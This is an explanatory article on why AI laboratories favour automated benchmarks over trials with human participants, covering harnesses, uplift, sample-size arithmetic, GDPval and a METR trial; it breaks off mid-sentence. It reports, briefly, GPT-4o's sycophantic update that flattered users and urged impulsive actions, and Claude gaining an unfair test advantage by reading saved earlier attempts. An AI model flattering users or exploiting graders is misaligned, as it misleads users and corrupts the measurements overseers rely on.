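# Why AI laboratories rely on automated benchmarks rather than evaluations with human participants

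## Testing a model alone and testing people who use it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run evaluations to compare versions of a model and to look for dangerous abilities before release. The most common kind uses an automated benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program gives the model the tasks and scores its answers, and no user takes part. In a human-participant evaluation, people use the system to do a task, and researchers measure how well the people did.

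If a model answers nine in ten questions on a medical examination correctly, that score does not show whether patients who consult it make better decisions, because a patient also has to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and act on it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as common and particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

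### One automated test, step by step

The simplest automated test is a question with a stored answer. In Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a test consists of a dataset of inputs and target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that evaluates the answer. One sample item is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry".

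Agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, need a more elaborate test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of such a test. To test an agent that books flights, for example, engineers first write a task, consisting of an instruction to book a certain flight for a certain passenger, a practice copy of the reservation database, and a criterion for success. A harness, the software that runs the test, gives the model the instruction and the tools for searching and booking. The model then makes one attempt, called a trial, in which it searches, picks a flight, calls the booking tool and reports that it has finished. The harness records every message and tool call in a transcript.

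When the attempt ends, a grader checks the outcome. For a booking task, a few lines of code can check whether the reservation is in the database, regardless of whether the model said it made the booking. For answers with no single correct form, such as a reply to an angry customer, the grader is often a second language model that applies a written rubric. After grading, the harness restores the database to its starting state and the next attempt begins.

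A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Both figures are scores for the model alone, but the first matters to airline customers, who need the agent to succeed every time, and the second to a programmer who can try three patches and keep whichever works.

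Some tasks need a conversation, for example when a customer gives the details of a booking only after the agent asks for them. The harness can then use a second language model, called a simulated user, to write the customer's messages, so the test still runs without a person.

### One test with participants

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should evaluate people and AI systems working together. They sketch a first study to test whether an AI assistant helps programmers fix faults in software. Researchers would recruit programmers and give them real fault reports and requests from open-source projects. Some would work alone and others with an AI system. The researchers would then count the issues each programmer resolved, time the work and check the quality of the code.

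Programmers are assigned at random to work with or without the assistant. If they chose for themselves, the more skilled or more enthusiastic ones might favour it, and the gap between the groups would then partly reflect those differences as well as the assistant's effect. This design is called a randomised controlled trial, and it is also used in medicine to test drugs.

Such studies exist in several fields. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists about 16 studies of language models, six of them on biology or biological risk and the others on subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. All but one were randomised trials with at least two groups. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Each additional data point in these studies requires another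 participant, whereas in the flight-booking test it requires another run of a program.

### Graders, references and participants

An evaluation can involve people without testing whether the AI system helps them, and a phrase like "human evaluation" leaves their role unclear.

A human grader judges what the model produced. For example, doctors might rate a chatbot's answers to medical questions that they didn't need answered themselves. Much automated scoring also depends on human grading. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators check a model grader's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample.

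People can also do a benchmark's tasks without AI, which gives a reference for the model's score. A score of 10% could be poor or impressive, as NAAIMES points out, and a human result on the same tasks helps readers judge which. Because the quality of this reference depends on who the people were, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them.

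Measuring how much an AI system helps people requires testing people who can use it during a task. Suppose a model scores 80 on a set of problems and experts working alone score 60. Those two scores don't determine how well the experts would do with the model. They might reach 85 because they catch some of its mistakes, or stay at 60 because they distrust it. They could also drop to 55 because they accept wrong answers on problems they would have solved alone.

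The reference group and a trial's control group both consist of people working without AI, but evaluators compare the reference group's results with the model's, and the control group's with those of people who had the model. One group can serve both purposes. The study that Kulveit and colleagues sketch has four conditions: a human alone, the AI alone, and the two working together either in real time or in turns. The results of the people working alone can therefore be compared with those of both the AI alone and the teams.

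### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what comparable people achieve without it:

U = E[Y with AI] − E[Y without AI]

Y is the result that researchers measure for each person, and E is its average. If 70% of programmers with an assistant fix a fault and 55% of those without one do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers cannot observe the same person's result both with and without the assistant, because a programmer who has fixed a fault already knows the solution. They therefore assign people to the two groups at random and use each group's average to estimate what the other group would have achieved under the opposite condition.

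Y may be success, time, quality or later skill, and the choice can change the conclusion. When Y is time, a negative U is an improvement. A student with an assistant may finish more exercises today but solve fewer alone next week, which makes U positive for success and negative for later skill. The study that Kulveit and colleagues propose would detect this, because the programmers also attempt a separate set of problems unassisted before and after the session.

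Studies also need to define "without AI." In some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the control group had basic internet search; in others it had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee recalled that editors already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. The same assistant could produce a large uplift over a bare text editor but a small one over the tools programmers already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template in which a claim names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of uncertainty, the comparison condition and the period of the study.

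Some studies report uplift as a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, lists one trial with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio of 2.5 could mean a rise from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 75%, so readers also need the average without AI.

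The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the British institute uses it for help with harmful acts. OpenAI, the paper reports, rarely uses the term, and then only for changes in a model's own performance between versions, which involves no human participants. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it implies a benefit, although U can be zero or negative.

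A more basic objection is that a single number is the wrong goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried its protocol on volunteers and concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's work rather than formally test whether uplift occurred. Such a description can show why an assistant helped or failed, which an average cannot. It is less able to show how much of their success people would have had without the assistant, which is hard to measure without a comparison group.

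A company with a product on the market often has a narrower question, namely whether people do better with assistant A or with assistant B:

E[Y with A] − E[Y with B]

Comparing people who use assistant A with people who use assistant B doesn't require a group working without AI. The difference in their results equals the uplift of A minus the uplift of B, because both uplifts subtract the same "without AI" score, which cancels. Without that score, the comparison can't show whether either assistant helps. People using B may outscore people using A by ten points while people with no assistant outscore both. Companies usually estimate the difference with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of real users and compares results such as task completion.

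### An invented example

In this invented example, a city is choosing between two models to help residents fill in claims for housing support. The benchmark has 100 written cases, each containing every fact the claim requires. Model A completes 90 correctly and model B completes 80.

The city then runs a trial in which groups of 100 residents each prepare a claim. In the group without AI, 60 get it right. In each of the other groups, 70 residents give the model all the necessary facts and 30 leave something out, such as a second income. Model A fills the gap with a plausible guess and gets 63 of the 70 complete claims and 9 of the 30 incomplete ones right, 72 in all. Its drafts read smoothly and show no working, so residents notice and correct only 4 of the 28 errors. Model B prompts residents for the missing fact, which they supply, and gets 80 of the 100 drafts right. It also lists the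 figures it used beside each answer, and residents catch 10 of its 20 errors.

| Invented results, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark cases correct, model alone | 90 | 80 |
| Drafts correct, working from residents' information | 72 | 80 |
| Errors that residents noticed and corrected | 4 | 10 |
| Claims correct in the end | 76 | 90 |
| Uplift over the 60 correct without AI | +16 | +30 |

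Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B when tested alone, but 14 points lower when people use the models. Most of the reversal comes from the questions B asks. If residents had spotted B's errors only as rarely as they spotted A's, B would still have scored about 83. If everyone had supplied all the facts from the start, A would have scored about 91, slightly ahead of B. The benchmark could not measure the value of asking questions because its cases had no missing facts, and it included no people who might notice an error. Real experiments have also found that people can get worse results with the more accurate system, though how often this happens is a separate question.

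The benchmark's arithmetic is correct, but it has a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It measured how well the model completed fully specified claims, while the city wanted to know whether the model would help residents. NAAIMES warns that choosing to automate scoring can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. Anthropic reports a real case on a smaller scale. In a flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that produced a better solution for the customer, but the test recorded this as a failure.

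Trials with people have the same weakness if researchers choose a poor outcome measure. For example, an assistant may raise essay marks by making the prose more fluent without changing the writers' reasoning. A randomized trial would correctly show that the assistant raised the marks, but if the researchers wanted to know about reasoning, the result would be what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

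### When the model-alone score is the right measure

The model-alone score is the right measure when the system will work without a person and the test resembles the job. Suppose the same city has complete files for 50,000 old claims and wants software to recalculate them overnight, with nobody to answer questions or read drafts. Model A is the better choice here, and a trial with residents would have led the city to choose the wrong model. The model-alone score is also close to accurate when people give the model a whole task with all its facts and accept whatever it returns, because they add little that could change the result.

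Many real systems fall between these cases. Kulveit and colleagues, who want far more testing with people, accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own. They add that operators monitor fleets of these cars and that drivers have to take over when the system reaches its limits. The car's record is enough to show how often it reaches them, but only a test with drivers can measure whether they take over in time.

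## Where evaluations enter a laboratory's development cycle

A laboratory tests a model many times before releasing it. Before starting the next experiment, a researcher who has changed the training data wants to know whether the change helped. A manager deciding on a release can wait longer but needs to know how users will react.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes its development process. Engineers start from a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. They train it further on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Teams often test many small changes to this process separately and then combine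 them in a single model, which becomes a candidate for release.

### From a training change to a candidate

Suppose a team adds new examples to the training data to make a model better at repairing software. During training, the team saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. To decide whether to keep, change or drop the examples, the team needs to know whether a checkpoint trained with them performs better than one trained without them. An automated suite can start as soon as the checkpoint exists, because the tasks and scoring program are ready and nobody has to recruit participants.

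Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which contain tasks the model mostly fails and so leave room for the score to rise, from regression tests, which contain tasks it already handles. The score on a regression test should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken. Once a model does well on a capability test, engineers can move the tasks into the regression suite.

Improving one behaviour can damage another, as Anthropic found when it built tests for web search in its chatbot. A model that searches every time would do well on a test of only questions that need a search. The team therefore mixed questions about the weather, which need a search, with questions such as who founded Apple, which don't. The team revised the model's instructions and the test many times to get the balance right, and needed new scores to judge each round.

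Engineers can also run a benchmark suite on every commit, which is a change saved to a product's shared code. That code includes the model's instructions and tools, so a commit can make the product worse even if the model stays the same. If ten engineers each commit one change a day, the suite runs 50 times in a working week. Testing each change in trials with human participants would take 50 rounds of recruitment.

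Some people who use benchmarks say that poor scores can redirect or end development work. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. The group included engineers, academics, policy researchers, a nurse and a venture capitalist, so it isn't a sample of laboratory staff. One research scientist on the product side said that when scores fell, colleagues looked for mistakes and sometimes worked late trying to get another checkpoint into a release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project.

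In these interviews, a low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it approved. A senior engineer compared benchmarks to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Likewise, if the tasks and scoring stay the same, a clear drop between two checkpoints of one model is a reason to investigate, even when the tasks poorly represent what users do.

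A low score can also come from a fault in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks' results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, it scored 95%. Anthropic therefore doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Automated testing still takes a lot of human work, but most of it goes into building and repairing the test, which can then run again the same day.

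### From a candidate to a release

Once the separate changes are combined into a candidate model, product and safety staff decide whether real users should see it. At OpenAI in 2025, the review included offline evaluations (tests on stored datasets) of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spent significant time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

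Safety tests could block a release. Most of them concerned harm that a malicious user might do directly. OpenAI also checked whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Red teamers inside and outside the company tried to get past these models' safeguards.

If the candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two side-by-side responses, and their patterns of use. An A/B test takes days or weeks to produce a clear result, according to Anthropic, so it suits a few finished candidates better than dozens of small changes. After a release, engineers watch the live product for problems that the earlier tests missed.

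### One grader for measuring and training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and an automated benchmark already has a program that produces one. Take a task in which the model has to repair a faulty piece of software, and the grader is a set of stored tests that pass only if the repair works. In one common method, training then goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the task, and the model writes several repairs, for example four.
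2. The grader runs the stored tests on each repair and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Suppose the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The training program compares each score with the average, which is 0.5. It adjusts the model so that the two passing repairs become more likely and the two failing ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model gets the next task, and the cycle repeats.

An evaluation stops after the second step and reports the average. In symbols, if r(x, y) is the score for response y to task x, the evaluator estimates

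J = E[r(x, y)]

while the training program changes the model to make J larger. Both use the same tasks, practice environment and grader. A laboratory that pays to build them can therefore use them to measure a model and to train it, whereas the results of a trial with participants only measure. In practice, a laboratory combines several scores. OpenAI gives different weights to reward signals that reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

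A trial with people can't supply rewards at this rate. A hypothetical training run with 1,000 adjustments and 500 responses for each needs 500,000 scores. If someone spent an hour using each response for a real task, the scoring would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Hiring more people would shorten the wait, but they would still have to finish scoring each batch before the model could write the next one.

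A trial also produces the wrong kind of number for training. It estimates an average difference between groups of people, each of whom may have read dozens of the model's replies. That average doesn't show which replies helped, so the training program can't use it to determine which ones to make more likely.

People's opinions can enter training faster when developers collect ratings of responses, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as rewards. Users also rate responses while using a product, and the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew had a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click records whether someone liked a response, which may differ from whether it helped them.

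Training on a grader also makes its scores less trustworthy, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. If those tests had supplied rewards, training would have reinforced this behaviour. The research scientist who described the late nights also told Hardy and colleagues that his team rarely reports a single number, although developers want one to optimise. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A laboratory can reserve some tasks for testing to check whether the model has merely learned the training tasks, but if the same grader scores both sets, its mistakes affect both.

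### Where people appear in Anthropic's guide

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares six ways to learn how well an agent works:

| Method | What happens | Stated strengths | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | A program tests the agent without real users | Fast and reproducible; can run on every commit; no effect on users | Effort to build and maintain; false confidence if tasks don't match real use |
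| Production monitoring | Engineers track measurements and errors in the live product | Shows real behaviour at scale; catches problems that artificial tests miss | Problems reach users first; noisy signals; no correct answers to grade against |
| A/B testing | Users get different versions of the product | Measures user outcomes such as task completion; controls for other influences | Takes days or weeks; tests only changes that the team deploys; gives little sign of why results changed |
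| User feedback | Users report bugs or click thumbs-down | Finds unexpected problems, with real examples | Sparse and self-selected; tilted towards severe problems; rarely includes reasons |
| Manual transcript review | People read the agent's conversations | Catches subtle faults; builds a sense of how the agent fails | Slow; uneven coverage; reviewers tire or differ |
| Systematic human studies | Trained raters grade the agent's output | Best-quality judgements; can handle subjective tasks | Expensive and slow; raters disagree; specialist fields need experts |

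Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations before launch and on each change to the agent, then A/B testing significant changes once a product has enough users. It advises teams to reserve systematic human studies for calibrating model graders or judging subjective outputs where agreement among people is the standard.

This advice is about human graders, not participants. Of the six listed methods, A/B testing is the one that measures user outcomes, although Anthropic also classifies it as human grading elsewhere in the guide. An A/B test has no group working without AI, so a team could use all six methods and still not know how its users would do without the agent.

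The guide also describes teams that relied on people first and automated later. Anthropic initially improved Claude Code, its programming agent, with feedback from employees and outside users. It then added automated tests, first for narrow qualities such as concision and later for broader ones such as over-engineering. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to model graders, with people periodically checking the graders' work.

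The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed considered human evaluation irreplaceable for models that people use directly, but many said the expense of human annotation deterred them. The people who tested a model by hand were most often its own developers. Developers can catch mistakes this way, but they know far better than most users what the model can do and how to ask for it.

### GDPval: from expert graders to model graders

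Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used expert graders for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and then tried to automate the grading. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a finished human product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A professional needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

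Other experts in the same occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model, which at an hour each is close to a year of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in 2025, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time.

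The experts also explained their choices, and the researchers learned that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. They then prompted it to check its work and inspect its files as images. The new prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and graders preferred its work five percentage points more often.

OpenAI then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure how well it matched the experts, the researchers gave each verdict a value of 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as

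agreement = E[1 − |H − A|]

where H is an expert's verdict and A is the automated grader's. Two identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as 0.5. The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on this measure, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that tossed a coin to pick a winner would score 50%, so the automated grader covered about three quarters of the distance between chance and the experts.

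OpenAI's grader was least reliable on the comparison that matters most when developing a new model, which is with the laboratory's last good one. Agreement was highest for weak models, because experts could easily tell their work from a professional's and seldom preferred it. It was lower for OpenAI's capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or programming languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

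Even with expert graders, GDPval tests the model alone. The prompt contains the full context of the task, whereas at work people often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time experts could save by trying a model first and doing the job themselves if the result was poor. They calculated this from assumed ways of working, not from a trial of how experts actually used the model, so the estimate depends on those assumptions.

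Later users of the tasks have automated more of the process. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the 220 published tasks as a benchmark named GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models do the work as agents and cannot ask a user anything. A language model then compares two anonymous submissions and picks the better one. The first version used one judge, Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of three replaced it in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In version 2.1, the panel is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and the software picks one of them for each comparison.

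The scale is also now anchored to a model instead of human work. The June version set experts' work at about 1,000 points, while version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard with models released up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points. Its nine-point lead over the next model was well within the margin of error of 26 points either way.

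Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that one judge's preference for its own model family decides the ranking. The judges could still share a bias, such as favoring polished layout, and more comparisons wouldn't remove it. OpenAI's agreement figure doesn't establish how closely this panel matches experts, because OpenAI measured a different grader on older models.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

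In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and its own testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, which ran in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

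Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

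The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The evidence on both sides of this decision came from people, since the A/B test recorded real users' reactions and the expert testers gave their impressions. OpenAI gave more weight to the signals it could count than to the testers' impressions. In Hardy and colleagues' interviews, from the previous September, product staff had been wary of launching on benchmark scores. One software developer had never seen a launch decided on a benchmark score, and the research scientist who cited Goodhart's law wanted companies to bring in test users. OpenAI did test its update with users, and their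 approval led it to make the wrong decision.

The choice of measures may explain part of this. OpenAI used thumbs clicks in training the update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people tend to approve of agreeable responses, training on their clicks makes a model more agreeable and also improves its results in a test that counts clicks. OpenAI doesn't make this argument, but it says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence.

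OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and add sycophancy evaluations to its review.

It is hard to judge from this case how much weight testers' impressions deserve, since the case became public because the testers were right. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, and a company that held back every update that made testers uneasy would release very little. Automated sycophancy tests are easier to defend, because once people have identified a fault, engineers can write tasks that detect it and run them on every later checkpoint. Such a test might have stopped this update before any user saw it.

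### Results published around a launch

When OpenAI launches a major new model, it publishes a system card, a document that describes its safety testing. Readers of system cards and launch announcements can easily mistake a benchmark that people helped create and grade for a test of people using the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% on GDPval depended on people who wrote the tasks, produced the work for comparison and graded the results, but none of them used Claude to do a job.

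Rankings by outside organisations can also disagree because they use different evidence. When Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. It scored 57 points, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Arena, where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, the same model came seventh in coding.

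Both rankings could be right despite the gap, since the index covers much more than coding and voters may care about qualities that its graders ignore. Arena adds the judgement of real users, but a vote records only which answer someone preferred. A programmer choosing an assistant couldn't learn from either ranking how much more work they could finish with Gemini than with a rival.

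## What it costs to detect a difference

To tell whether programmers finish more work with one assistant than with another, or whether one model outperforms another on a benchmark, researchers need enough data to distinguish a real difference from chance. In the invented housing example, model A completed 90 of 100 cases and model B completed 80, but a different set of 100 cases would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is roughly how much a score would typically shift if someone repeated the test with new cases. For a success rate p on n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3 percentage points for A and 4 for B.

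The standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.2 to 19.8 points. Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

### Where the noise comes from

Tasks differ in difficulty, so a score depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose. A model's score also varies between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on its third.

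*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how such gaps arise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In one pair of runs, the same model ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that in theory makes its output repeatable. The first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical, but then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

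A trial with participants has these sources of noise and others. Participants differ in skill, and these differences are often larger than any effect the assistant could have. They also use the assistant differently. One person may accept its first answer, while another asks for three revisions or ignores it. If people grade the results, they may disagree about what counts as good work.

More data reduces noise only if it is the right kind of data. Miller splits a model's score on a question into its average over many attempts, x, and the luck of a single attempt, which has variance σ². Variance is the square of the standard error, and for an average over n questions it is

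(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third. Even unlimited repetition would cut it by only two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

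### Five points, with people and with models

Suppose about half of all people succeed at a task, and researchers want to detect a 5-point difference between two groups. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is the statistical power. Each group then needs

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

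people, where p is the success rate, d is the difference, and the two z values are 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The result is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group and 3,140 in all.

Two models can attempt the same tasks, which removes much of the noise. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference between them. If q is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds, the number of tasks needed is

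n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (q − d²) / d²

If only the first model succeeds on 10% of tasks and only the second succeeds on 5%, q is 15%, and about 460 tasks are enough to detect the difference.

Both calculations assume that the people or tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, that each contributes one pass or fail, and that nobody drops out. The benchmark figure depends heavily on q, the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. If q is 30% instead of 15%, the figure rises to about 930 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs over 500 tasks. This implies that two runs of the same agent have different outcomes on about 22% of tasks, so 15% is probably too low for some agents.

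Miller gives a more general version of the formula, which allows for partial marks and repeated attempts:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d²

Here ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the gap between the two models' average scores, and K is the number of attempts each model makes at a question. For a 3-point difference, with ω² at 1/9 and no luck in individual attempts, he arrives at 969 questions and advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. (He derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. By his own formula that correlation gives 1/12, and about 730 questions.)

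Studies pay specialists far more than other participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the rate on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, at about $12 to $15 an hour. For a proposed study with 750 people, it estimates $9,000 to $11,250 in pay but only $200 to $400 in model costs. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid programmers $150 an hour for tasks that took two hours on average.

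*EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with a leading model costs several hundred dollars. At an assumed $500 a pass, testing two models once each costs about $1,000. If the older model's results are already on file, only the new model has to be run.

| Design for detecting 5 points | Work | Estimated pay or computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3,140 Prolific participants, one condition each | 3,140 hours | $38,000 to $47,000 |
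| 785 Prolific participants, both conditions | 1,570 hours | $19,000 to $24,000 |
| 3,140 programmers, one condition each | 6,280 hours | $942,000 |
| 785 programmers, both conditions | 3,140 hours | $471,000 |
| Two models, the same 500 tasks, one attempt each | 1,000 attempts | About $1,000 |

These prices leave out staff time and the cost of building the tasks. They are also for detecting a small difference, like one a laboratory might expect between two versions of a model. The number of people needed falls with the square of d, so a difference four times as large needs one sixteenth as many. A trial to detect an uplift of 20 points needs about 98 people per group, and paying them for an hour each on Prolific would cost under $3,000. Noise is therefore a much stronger argument against using participants to compare neighbouring checkpoints than against using them to test whether an assistant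 helps a lot.

Many existing trials can detect only large effects. The median study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 participants. A trial of that size, with two equal groups and a pass rate near 50%, reaches an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the difference is about 27 percentage points or more.

### Using each person more than once

The table's cheaper designs have each person do one task with the AI system and one without it, in random order. Subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation in skill. The number of people needed is then

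n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / d²

where r is the correlation between a person's two results. With r at 0.5, 785 people are enough in total, and they do half as many tasks as the 3,140 people in separate groups. At 0.7 the number falls to about 470, close to the benchmark's 460.

A person's results in two conditions are rarely as consistent with each other as two models' results on identical tasks. This is partly because researchers have to give each person a different task in each condition, and the difference in difficulty adds noise. What someone learns in the first condition can also affect their results in the second.

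The same correlation makes a trial more expensive if each person does several tasks but stays in one condition. A skilled person tends to succeed at all of them, so ten results from one person provide less information than one result from each of ten people. The number of results has to grow by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of tasks per person. With ten tasks each and r at 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 1,570 results per group become about 8,600, from some 860 people. Recruitment gets easier, but the pay is 5.5 times as high. However many tasks each person does, the trial still needs at least 785 people per group.

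Benchmarks have the same problem when questions come in sets, such as several about one passage of text. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error for Anthropic models roughly tripled. A test with that much overlap needs roughly nine times as many questions as the simple formula implies.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in a trial of the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The tasks came from open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

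Each programmer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They generally recorded their screens as they worked, and reported how long each issue took. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

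The researchers wanted to estimate

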